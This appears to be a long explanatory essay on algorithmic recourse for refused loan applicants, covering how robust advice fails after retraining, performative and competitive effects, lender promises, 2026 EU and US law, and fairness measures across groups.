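A robustness score can look good because it leaves out the people for whom a method found no working action. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore also report coverage and current validity. Coverage is the share of people for whom a method returns any action, and current validity is the share of those actions that lead to the desired prediction from the base network.

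On the wine data, ROAR returned an action for every request, but the base network approved only 72.8% of those actions. Empirical robustness among the approved actions was 93.1%, so 67.8% of requests led to a lasting approval. The nearest-person baseline, which has no protection against model shift, reached 82.0%. On breast cancer, APΔS ran out of time on about a tenth of requests, which lowered its share of lasting approvals from 58.5% to 53.1%.

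Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and dataset. On the diabetes data, Stępka and colleagues found that ROAR's actions still worked after the classifier changed about 42% of the time, while Kostrzewa and Zięba found 93%. The two tests used different networks, settings and kinds of change. In Stępka's test, ROAR's average l1 distance was 10.9 and no other method's exceeded 1.5, so something had probably gone wrong with the search or the local approximation. Ahmed and colleagues reran ROAR's original experiments, and only 36 of their 72 results came within 15% of the published figures. The validity figures mostly matched, but the costs often didn't.

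Their own robustness test is closer to a real correction of records. They generated actions for a neural network trained on the German credit data and checked them on one trained on the corrected version. RBR's future validity was 76%, ROAR's was 68%, and APΔS's was 42%. LARR, Kayastha and colleagues' method, which balances a prediction against the worst case, reached 100%, but it found no valid action for a neural network on a dataset about reoffending. Each test included at most 50 people, so small differences between methods mean little.

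Including actions that fail today can change a validity score a great deal. DiRRAc's current validity of 0.78 and future validity of 0.75 on the German data cover every action it generated. Counting only the actions that the present network approves, as Kostrzewa and Zięba do, could put the future validity anywhere from 0.68 to 0.96, depending on how many of the actions that fail today would succeed later.

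## Failures caused by the advice or by the lender

In all of these tests, the researchers changed the classifier themselves, and nobody in the new training data had acted on the advice. The robust methods also assume that the classifier changes for reasons other than people following the advice. DiRRAc, for example, fixes its ambiguity set before it searches for an action, so the worst distribution it considers doesn't depend on how many people follow the advice.

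That description fits a recession, but it fits less well when a lender gives thousands of refused applicants similar advice, retrains on the loans it makes to them, has a fixed sum to lend and sets its own cutoff.

### When followers change the training data

The applicant who borrows £5,000 from a cousin and returns it once the loan comes through is no more likely to repay the lender than before. If the lender's score comes from a logistic regression, the applicant's original score of −0.5 means a 38% chance of repaying. The cousin's money moves the applicant to (0.5, 0.875), where the score is 0 and half of past borrowers repaid, but the applicant's own chance is still 38%. If the lender approves several such people and retrains a model flexible enough to learn the repayment rate at each profile, the rate at (0.5, 0.875) falls below 50%. The lender then refuses the next person who gets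 there, even one who saved the money.

Extra margin delays this. At (1.003, 0.920), where the score is 0.338, 58% of past borrowers repaid. The repayment rate there stays above one half until about 41% of the group are people who followed the advice and have a 38% chance of repaying. The protection from the margin therefore depends on how many people the lender advises, which DiRRAc's formula does not include.

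*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies failures caused by performative advice, which is advice that changes the next model's training data when people act on it. In its example, a firm screens applicants for software jobs using two features, a master's degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of skill, while GitHub activity is an effect of it.

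An action sets a feature to a new value and cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Earning a degree makes someone more skilled, but installing a tool that posts to GitHub every day improves their profile without changing their skill. If many people install such a tool, GitHub activity stops predicting skill.

König and colleagues assume that the firm retrains on a mixture of its original applicants and refused applicants who have followed the advice, gets the most accurate possible model for that mixture, and keeps its cutoff fixed. They call a recourse method performatively valid if the retrained model accepts every profile that the original model accepted, whatever the share of followers in the mixture. They prove that the two models agree on those profiles exactly when, among people with the same profile, knowing who acted on advice doesn't help predict who is qualified. The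 borrowed savings example fails this condition.

If no unobserved factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. Either the action changes an effect, as the GitHub tool does, or the decision or the advice already depended on an effect. König and colleagues illustrate the second, less obvious way with a case in which the advice is to get a degree.

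- Half the applicants have a degree. All of them are active on GitHub, and 55% are qualified.
- Of those without a degree, 45% are qualified, and they are exactly the ones active on GitHub.
- The firm accepts any profile for which at least half the people are qualified, so it refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

None of the refused people are qualified, and the firm advises them to get a degree. Of those who follow the advice, 18% become qualified, but they all look identical to the original degree holders, 55% of whom were qualified. Once followers make up 20% of the mixture, only 43% of the people with a degree are qualified, and the retrained model refuses all of them, including those who had a degree from the start. A share of just over 7% is enough to cause this.

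Two conditions rule out this problem for advice that changes only causes. One is that the unobserved influences take new values each time, like a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The other is that the profiles before and after the action contain the same information about those influences, which holds for linear relationships with additive noise. Advice that changes effects may still have the problem under these conditions.

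### Three recourse methods after retraining

König and colleagues compared three methods.

- A counterfactual explanation recommends the nearest profile that the model accepts.
- Causal recourse recommends the least costly action that will probably lead to acceptance, counting its knock-on effects on other features.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse recommends the least costly action that will probably make the person qualified.

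The experiments used five kinds of artificial data and a model of college grades fitted to real records, each with one cause and one effect. The classifier was then retrained on mixtures in which people who had followed the advice supplied a third of the data. With the first two methods, acceptance rates dropped sharply, by nearly 80% on the college data. With the improvement-focused method, they didn't change in any setting, including some that the theory doesn't cover.

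The experiments made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the first two methods always recommended changing the effect. The results therefore show how badly such advice fails when many people follow it, but not how often real advice is like this. The improvement-focused method also needs a causal model, which a lender may not have, but it would have avoided the mistake in the degree example as long as its target was above an 18% chance of becoming qualified.

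Performative validity adds a new reason to prefer advice that improves people's real prospects, since other advice tends to stop working once enough people follow it. The lender also has a motive to retrain, because giving recourse typically lowers the accuracy of even the best possible classifier, according to a 2024 result by Fokkema and co-authors that König and colleagues cite.

A lender could instead account for people's responses when training its model. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the ambiguity set depend on the model in use. Their lender deploys a model, observes how people respond, retrains for the worst distribution near the new data, and repeats. If changes in the model shift the data only mildly, the process settles at a stable point, where retraining returns the same model. Advice based on that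 model would still work after retraining. But the method trains classifiers and doesn't choose actions for applicants, and its guarantee requires a bound on how strongly people respond, which a lender would have to estimate.

### When places are limited

Advice can cause its own failure even when everyone who follows it becomes a better borrower. Suppose a lender can make four loans and ten people apply, with scores of 90, 80, 70, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 30 and 20, so the cutoff is 60. The same ten people will apply again in the next round, and nobody can raise their score by more than 20 points before then.

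If the lender advises everyone to reach 60, four people can do it. Three people then have scores of 90, 80 and 70, and five people with 60 compete for the last loan. If the lender draws lots, each of the five has a one in five chance of getting it.

| Advice | Who acts (by starting score) | Total points gained | Each follower's chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the old cutoff of 60 | 55, 50, 45, 40 | 50 | 20% |
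| Reach 65 | 55, 50, 45 | 45 | 33% |
| Reach 71 | 55 | 16 | 100% |
| Reach 61, given only to the applicant on 55 | 55 | 6 | 100% |

Advice that is robust to any plausible change in the feature weights can still fail here, because the scoring model stays the same while the cutoff moves. Allowing for a higher cutoff doesn't solve the problem either, because if the lender adds a margin of five points to everyone's advice, the cutoff also rises by five points. Whenever a refused applicant gains a loan, somebody else loses one, in this case the person who scored 60.

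Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, looks for the best advice for the whole group of refused applicants. The lender approves a fixed share of the population and chooses two things for each refused person: whether to recommend any action, and what score to aim for. The objective is to minimise

C − λV,

where C is the average cost over everyone initially refused, including costs that people bear for nothing, V is their average probability of approval after the cutoff has moved, and λ sets how much approval matters relative to cost.

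The difficulty is that each person's outcome depends on everyone else's advice through the cutoff. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Propose targets, and a strength of recommendation between 0 and 1 for each person.
2. Work out the least costly action that reaches each target within a cost budget.
3. Find the new cutoff at which the lender fills exactly its number of places.
4. Adjust the proposals in the direction that most improves the objective, taking into account how they move the cutoff.

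Step 4 needs a smooth function, so during training the algorithm replaces the sharp line between refusal and approval with a steep curve.

Jabbari tested the method on four real datasets and two artificial ones, approving 40% of people and setting the effort budget at 0.75 (in standard deviations, for the real data) unless an experiment varied them. Advice to reach the old cutoff took effort to follow but hardly raised people's chance of approval compared with doing nothing. Personal targets gave the highest approval rates but used most of the budget. In one comparison, they required an average effort of 0.695 to 0.745, depending on the dataset and scoring model, while a single target shared by everyone required 0.507 to 0.576. The shared target often gave a better trade-off at low and moderate approval rates. On Californian income data with a budget of 1.5, about 51% of refused people won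 approval under both approaches, but the average effort was 1.11 with personal targets and 0.61 with the shared one.

Leaving some people out saved a lot of wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, recommending action to everyone who could reach the old cutoff raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223 but the approval rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. However, the method can leave out more of one group than another, and its objective doesn't penalise this. On the Adult census data, it gave advice to 84% of the men and 67% of the women who had been refused but could reach the old cutoff. Approval rose by about 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women.

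These results all come from simulations, because none of the datasets records people acting on advice and competing again. Jabbari also assumes that the relationship between features and qualification stays the same after people act. The borrowed savings and the GitHub tool violate that assumption, so a lender with limited places and a feature people can game would face both problems at once.

### Changing budgets and repeated applications

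The number of places can change too. In *Better Luck Next Time*, Segal, George and colleagues describe a lender that chooses the most valuable set of loans within its budget. In their example the lender has $6,000, and four people ask for $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with repayment probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. The most valuable set is the last three loans, so the lender refuses the person most likely to repay. That person would need a repayment probability of 0.925 to displace the others, which nobody could work out from the classifier alone.

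Their method draws many possible budgets, groups of applicants and lender preferences from a known distribution, calculates the repayment probability the person would need in each case, and recommends reaching a probability high enough for, say, 90% of the cases. Unlike DiRRAc, it assumes the distribution is exactly right. In tests where only the budget varied, advice based on the current budget worked 82% of the time for loans and 68% for college admissions. The 90% version worked 92% of the time in both, but required about a fifth more effort for loans and 5% more for admissions. A version aimed at 70% required slightly less effort than advice based on the current budget and worked more often, because some people had applied in an unusually tight round and needed to change little or nothing. The method doesn't account for other applicants following the advice they receive.

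Ceccon and colleagues do allow for it, in a simulation with many rounds. New people apply in each round, a fixed number are accepted, and those refused receive advice meant to stay valid for T rounds. Some give up, especially after repeated failures or when the advice is demanding. Others try to make the changes, don't always succeed, and may wait before reapplying. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, picks the score that refused people should aim for, and a second agent works out the easiest way to reach it.

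Reliability is the share of people accepted among those who carried out the advice and reapplied in time. Feasibility is the share of refused people who made the changes and reapplied. Advice to reach the last cutoff was only about 40% reliable. Adding a fixed margin to the target raised reliability but made the advice harder to follow, and the learned targets gave a better trade-off in all four settings. Even so, at a reliability of about 95%, feasibility fell as T rose from one round to five, because advice that has to last longer must be more demanding.

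Ceccon and colleagues describe their advice as guaranteed for T rounds, but its reliability is an average from simulations. They acknowledge that they have no proof that their learning method converges, and real applicants might get poor advice while it is still learning.

### A promise instead of a margin

The lender decides when and how to retrain its classifier and where to set the cutoff. Expecting applicants to protect themselves against those changes overlooks the option of the lender honouring its own advice. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) notes that Wachter and colleagues suggested an organisation could agree by contract to give a person the outcome they want if they meet the stated terms within a set period.

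Suppose the lender promises to approve the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.65) for the next two years, and then a recession raises the cutoff from 1 to 1.1. The applicant's score is now −0.1, which means a 47.5% chance of repaying. If the lender gains £1,000 from each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default, it breaks even at 50% and expects to lose £50 by keeping its promise. Under the robust alternative, the applicant goes to (1.003, 0.920) and would still be approved after the same recession. But this requires about £2,200 more in savings and a higher income, whether or not a recession comes.

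The lender's expected loss on a promised loan is the sum of what it gains on repayment and what it loses on default, multiplied by how far the repayment probability has fallen below break-even. If it gains £1,000 or loses £5,000, it breaks even at a repayment probability of 83%, and a fall of 2.5 percentage points below that costs it £150. Advice is therefore cheap to honour after a small shift. If only the random seed has changed, the applicant is no riskier than before and honouring the advice should cost the lender very little, yet a robust method would require the applicant to do more to guard against the change.

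Large shifts make promises more expensive. If the cutoff rises to 1.5, the repayment probability in the first example drops to 38% and each promise costs £245. The lender also has to keep all its promises in the same bad year, when it can least afford them. A promise to someone who borrowed their savings from a cousin costs £245 even without a recession, so a lender that honours its advice has a strong reason to recommend only changes that improve repayment.

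If a lender can make only a limited number of loans, it has to reserve one for each applicant it promises a loan to. In the ten-person example, the lender could promise a loan to the applicant on 55, but not to all four people who could reach 60 unless it made more loans or turned away stronger applicants. Lenders would probably respond by making fewer promises, setting higher targets or charging more. A short promise with a modest margin still looks better for most applicants than a large margin alone, because the lender can spread small losses over many loans, while each applicant has only one.

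A lender can also retrain its classifier in a way that makes earlier advice more likely to stay valid. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes a method by Ferrario and Loi that does this by adding counterfactual examples to the training data. The same rule still applies to everybody, but the method also changes the classifier for people who never received advice. Unlike a contract, it makes approval more likely for applicants who followed the advice but doesn't entitle them to it.

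### What to tell the applicant about failure

A lender that makes no promise should at least say so, because the person may spend two years saving to follow its advice. It could also say when it expects to retrain the classifier and whether the number of loans is limited.

A lender would find it hard to state a single probability of failure honestly. For the profile (1.003, 0.920), the calculated figure was 2.3%, 11.2% or 40.4%, depending on the lender's assumptions, and none of these accounts for the effects of the advice itself. It would be more useful for the lender to report how many people followed its advice and reapplied, and how many of them it approved, which is the reliability that Ceccon and colleagues measure. The figures should be separate for each year, because failures tend to come together and an average would hide the bad years. Such a record leaves out people who gave up,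 and a lender with a new system won't have one. Even good disclosure only lets applicants decide whether to take the risk.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The National Law Review includes credit assessment among these high-risk uses. A recital, which states the provision's purpose, says the explanation should help people exercise their rights, according to the copy on Springlex.

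It is less clear when lenders must comply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying these systems, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't directly cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter (European Commission, *Article 86*). So the right to an explanation seems to apply already, even though the rules that determine which systems it covers are not yet in effect.

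The 2026 regulation also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before that December 2027 date from the Act, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender with an existing scoring system could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to it. The exemption doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

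None of this affects whether advice must last, because Article 86 concerns a decision the lender has already made. The same is true of EU data-protection law. AlgoSoc's comment on the two regimes finds that opinion has shifted towards reading a right to explanation into that law, and the Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 ruling on the mobile-phone customer that the firm must explain its assessment. But a lender could comply by stating what savings would have changed the result, then retrain its model the next day. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), asks for explanations that let people challenge decisions, which is also a different aim from making advice last.

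In the United States, the duty to give a refused applicant the principal reasons also concerns only the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued two circulars on this duty, one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and the other on whether lenders could pick reasons from a standard checklist that didn't match the real ones. The Bureau withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second as withdrawn too. The withdrawals didn't repeal the duty, but lenders now have less official direction on how specific their reasons must be. Neither the European rules nor the American duty obliges a lender to approve someone who returns after doing what it suggested. The applicant would need a promise in the contract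 for that.

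## Who pays for robustness and who bears the failures

Unless the lender promises to honour its advice, the applicant has to make the larger changes that robust advice requires, and loses that effort if the advice fails anyway. This burden may be much heavier for some groups than for others, and an average over all applicants doesn't show the difference.

### Four measures of fair recourse

Researchers have several ways to compare groups.

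- *Average cost* is the effort that refused people in a group need, on average, to win approval.
- *Access* is the share of a group's refused people who have any action that works.
- *Failure probability* is the chance that advice given to the group fails after the classifier changes.
- *Burden* counts only people who would have repaid. It is the average cost of recourse for those whom the lender wrongly refuses, multiplied by the share of good borrowers it wrongly refuses.

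These measures can conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay. The lender refuses 20 people in group A and 40 in group B, and half of those refused in each group would have repaid. Ten of the refused people in group B have an old default on file, which they can't change. The lender could keep its classifier or replace the old default with a feature that people can change over time. With the new feature it would refuse the same people, but those ten could reach approval at a recourse cost of 3 each.

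| Group and policy | Access | Average cost | Failure probability | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.125 |
| Group B, old default kept | 75% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Group B, old default replaced | 100% | 1.5 | 20% | 0.375 |
| Group B, old default replaced and margin removed | 100% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |

Replacing the feature helps ten people and harms nobody, but it makes group B look worse on both average cost and burden, because neither measure counted those ten people before. The lender can bring the average cost back to 1.0 by removing the margin from group B's advice, but then half of that advice fails. None of these policies equalises the burden, because the lender wrongly refuses a quarter of group B's good borrowers and an eighth of group A's.

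### Equal cost

Ustun and colleagues compared men and women in the German credit data who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. The cost of recourse could differ between them even when the model did not use gender.

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) changed the classifier to remove such differences. They measured a group's recourse by the average distance of its refused members from the decision boundary, and trained support vector machines with a penalty on the difference in this average between two groups. They argue that a lender can't equalise the effort of recourse through advice alone, because people who are told to do more than necessary are free to choose an easier action.

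With a linear classifier, the penalty cut the gap by 52% to 90% on the training data but by only 0% to 29% on new data. With curved boundaries, it cut the gap by 23% to 55% on new data, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The reduction may not last. In one simulated run in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), a lender applied the method repeatedly as people acted and reapplied. At first, people had to raise one feature to win approval, but fifteen rounds later they had to lower both.

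Even when a lender's decisions are fair, refused applicants in one group may have to raise their incomes more than those in another. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with above-average income, a rule that perfectly identifies good borrowers in this example. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. The lender refuses half of each group, but the average refused person is 1.6 units below the cutoff in the group with more spread-out incomes and 0.8 units below in the other.

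They also object that distance to the boundary ignores knock-on effects, such as a higher income leading to higher savings. Their group measure therefore uses the cost of the cheapest action in a causal model. Their stricter individual measure compares a person's recourse cost with what it would have been if they had belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership had changed too. Equal average costs across groups don't guarantee fairness by this test, because one person's disadvantage can cancel out another's advantage.

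On the Adult census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone has a high income, one study found that a woman's cost of recourse would have been 61.5 lower if both her sex and her nationality had been different. She was an older non-US national working 25 hours a week without pay, and her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an older American man, the action would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The advice is worse for her, but the size of the gap means little, because the cost of 67 is 92 minus 25, which counts one more weekly hour of work about as much as one more level of education.

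A classifier that uses only features unaffected by group membership satisfies the individual measure, provided that people in every group can take the same actions at the same cost. This restriction can reduce accuracy, which fell from 86.5% to 65.5% on one artificial dataset. Gupta and colleagues' method cut accuracy to 68.1% on that dataset, a worse result than in its original tests.

Recourse can also treat similar individuals unequally, even when no groups are involved. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe two applicants with similar finances, one of whom needs a small rise in income while the other needs a large rise and other changes. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) requires both similar advice for similar individuals and equitable advice across groups.

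### The burden of wrongful refusal

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* that equal average cost can hide large disparities. If a lender refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size, the average cost per refused person can be identical even though ten times as many people in the second group bear it. They first correct for this by multiplying the average cost by the refusal rate. On artificial data, this correction revealed disparities between groups that had looked equal under two classifiers designed for fair recourse.

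Their main measure is the social burden, the last of the four measures above. They also object to judging fairness by the gap between groups, because a lender can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. They recommend looking at the burden on the worst-off group as well.

Their training method, MISOB, works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Calculate the cost of recourse for each good borrower it refuses.
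3. Retrain, giving more weight to each of these people in proportion to their share of the total cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The experiments tested MISOB on the Adult data with a neural network and three ways of finding actions. The table shows the results for one of these, which searches in growing spheres around each person.

| Groups compared | Worst burden, ordinary training | Worst burden, MISOB | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, MISOB |
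|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Gender | 4.73 | 2.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Race and gender | 5.13 | 3.37 | 1.79 | 1.32 |

Accuracy was 82%, compared with 81% for ordinary training. In the race comparison, the gap grew even though the burden fell for every racial group, which supports the paper's argument about gaps. A lender that looked only at the gap would have kept the ordinary classifier.

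MISOB doesn't require data on race or gender, which makes it easier to use. But without that data, it doesn't single out the worst-off group, despite the "minimax" in its full name. It reduces large individual burdens, which happened to help the worst-off groups in these tests. Calculating the burden requires knowing who was wrongly refused. The Adult data make this possible by recording everyone's income, but a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The burden also counts the cost of an action only once, even if the next classifier refuses the person again.

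### How robustness can widen the gaps

The closed-form failure probability shows how a robust method can treat groups unequally. Suppose the lender uses a separate classifier for newcomers to the country. It has the same weights and cutoff as the classifier for established residents but was trained on a quarter as many past loans. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of loans, so each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.2 for newcomers and 0.1 for residents.

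When ρ is zero, keeping the worst-case failure probability at 20% requires a margin of two standard deviations, which is 0.2 for residents and 0.4 for newcomers. If newcomers get a margin of only 0.2, or one standard deviation, their worst-case failure probability is 50%. The table applies these margins to a resident and a newcomer who both start at the loan applicant's profile, (0.5, 0.25).

| Applicant | Margin | l2 cost | Worst-case failure | Failure if normal | Cost per expected approval, worst case |
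|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.2 | 0.84 | 20% | 2.3% | 1.05 |
| Newcomer, same margin | 0.2 | 0.84 | 50% | 15.9% | 1.68 |
| Newcomer, same guarantee | 0.4 | 1.35 | 20% | 2.3% | 1.68 |

The lender can give the newcomer and the resident equal costs or equal chances of failure, but not both. To get the same guarantee as the resident, the newcomer must save about £8,600 more instead of £5,400. The last column divides the cost by the probability of approval, and the result for the newcomer is about the same with either amount.

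Ordinary recourse doesn't create this gap. If both applicants stop at the boundary and the parameters scatter symmetrically, each needs 0.5 units of effort and fails half the time. With a margin of 0.2 and normally distributed parameters, both fail much less often, but the newcomer is about seven times as likely to fail as the resident. The newcomer is still better off with the margin, so the disparity is a reason to check failure rates separately for each group, not to withhold the margin.

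The same thing can happen with a single classifier. A person's score is more uncertain if it depends on features with poorly estimated weights. If few past borrowers had foreign credit records, for example, anyone who relies on such records will need a larger margin.

This follows from the formula, and there seems to be no published test of DiRRAc that reports failures by group. The closest measurement is by Jabbari, who looked for actions within a fixed budget that all 24 linear models in a set would approve. The gap between groups' success rates was generally larger than with a single model. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap between people under 40 and older people was 36.7 percentage points at a budget of 5 and 19.6 at a budget of 10. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. The confidence intervals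 were often wide, and the test can't separate unequal uncertainty from other causes, such as one group starting further from the boundary.

There is also some evidence that models are less certain about some groups than others. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) measures the share of people who would keep the same prediction if some training labels were wrong. On COMPAS, this share was highest for White women and lowest for Black men and women. But when the researchers assumed that the errors came from under-policing of White people, the differences nearly disappeared, and Black men had the most stable predictions. These results concern predictions, not recourse, but they suggest that the group most at risk depends on the kind of change the lender expects.

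### The worst future and the worst-off group

The worst-component objective protects against the worst mixture component, which is a kind of future, such as mass layoffs. This is easy to confuse with protecting the worst-off group of people, because both involve minimising the highest number on a list.

Suppose a lender can adopt either of two classifiers, F and G, and gives robust advice with each. Of the people it refuses, 80% are employees and 20% are self-employed. The table shows how often the advice fails.

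| Classifier | People | Ordinary retraining | Mass layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Employees | 10% | 20% |
| F | Self-employed | 45% | 40% |
| F | Everyone | 17% | 24% |
| G | Employees | 18% | 30% |
| G | Self-employed | 20% | 30% |
| G | Everyone | 18% | 30% |

A lender that wants the lowest overall failure rate in the worst future will choose F, which has a rate of 24%, compared with 30% for G. But under F, nearly half of self-employed applicants fail in an ordinary year. A lender that wants the lowest failure rate for the worst-off group will choose G, although more applicants fail overall after layoffs.

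Applying the worst-component objective to each person separately doesn't solve this, because it finds the safest action for that person across the possible futures without comparing their risk with anyone else's. If the newcomer's parameters are twice as uncertain as the resident's in every component, the newcomer still has a higher risk at the same margin.

The reasons for focusing on the worst case also differ between futures and groups. Only one future will happen, and a lender might ignore the mixture weights because it doesn't know how likely layoffs are. Every group is affected whichever future happens, and the lender knows how many of its applicants are self-employed, so uncertainty is no reason to ignore group sizes. The case for protecting the worst-off group has to be moral, for instance that a large harm to a few people matters more than a small benefit to many.

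### Do fair predictions bring fair recourse?

Lenders already have standard methods for making approval rates more equal. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether these methods also make recourse more equal. They generated 3,357 actions using five datasets (mostly on credit), three kinds of model and three ways of finding actions.

Reweighting, which adjusts how much each training record counts, often made approval rates more equal. On the Taiwanese credit data, a linear model's approval rate for creditworthy women rose from 73% to 91% of the rate for creditworthy men. But averaged over the experiments, the gap between disadvantaged and other applicants in how far they had to move grew from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighting moves the boundary towards profiles that are rare in the disadvantaged group, though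 they didn't measure this directly.

They favour preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes records near the boundary. On the Adult data, it raised women's approval rate from about a third of men's to between 92% and 112% of men's. But it also made qualified women 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to be approved as qualified men, well outside the 0.8 to 1.25 range that Cavus and Yardimci accept as fair.

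The search method affected the disparity between groups more than the model did. A search that balanced several goals produced almost no gap in distance, while copying the nearest approved person required significantly more effort from disadvantaged groups. A lender could therefore reduce the disparity without changing its classifier.

The study didn't test whether the recommended actions still worked after the classifier changed. One of its measures also penalizes robustness, because it treats any excess of the predicted probability over the cutoff as a burden. That excess takes effort to reach, but it also protects the applicant when the classifier changes. If one group's advice overshoots the cutoff by more than another's, that group might be putting in more effort for advice that also stays valid longer.

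### People who can change less

All of these comparisons depend on an accurate account of what people can change. In Budde and colleagues' work on individual constraints, a solver with full knowledge of the causal relationships in a simulated loan dataset found realistic recourse for 96% of people who could change all four changeable features, 80% of those who could change three, 54% of those who could change two, and 22% of those who could change one.

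Budde and colleagues then built a simulation in which race had no effect on anyone's finances or on the lender's decisions, but did affect which two of the four features a person was likely to be able to change. Once they included these constraints, the cost and realism of the advice differed between racial groups, and non-white women had the most costly and least realistic advice. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would miss these differences. The researchers chose the constraints themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how large such disparities are in practice.

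Constraints also increase the effort that robustness requires. The table shows what the loan applicant must do to reach the boundary, and what they must do to keep the worst-case failure probability at 20% when each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| What the applicant can change | Cost to reach the boundary | Cost with a 20% guarantee | Extra cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
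| Savings only | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Income only | 0.83 | 1.62 | 0.79 |

Someone who can change only their income already has to make the most effort, and needs more than twice as much extra effort as someone who can change both features to get the same protection. If the lender sets the same effort limit for everyone, people with the fewest options will be the most likely to get weak advice or none.

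### Who else could pay

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that changing the classifier puts the cost of fairer recourse on the lender, and propose public subsidies instead. In their income example, no useful classifier can equalise rejected applicants' average distance to the cutoff across the two groups, because the difference lies in people's incomes. They simulate a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in the more spread-out group whose income is more than 1.5 units below the cutoff. This leaves every approval decision unchanged but cuts the gap in average distance from 0.80 to about 0.12.

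Where the gap comes from a lack of data, the lender is better placed to close it. Four times as many newcomer records would halve the sampling error, so each newcomer would need about £3,250 less in savings to get the same 20% guarantee as residents. To get those records, the lender would have to lend to more newcomers, some of whom would default. Extra records also wouldn't protect anyone against a recession, which could affect newcomers and residents differently.
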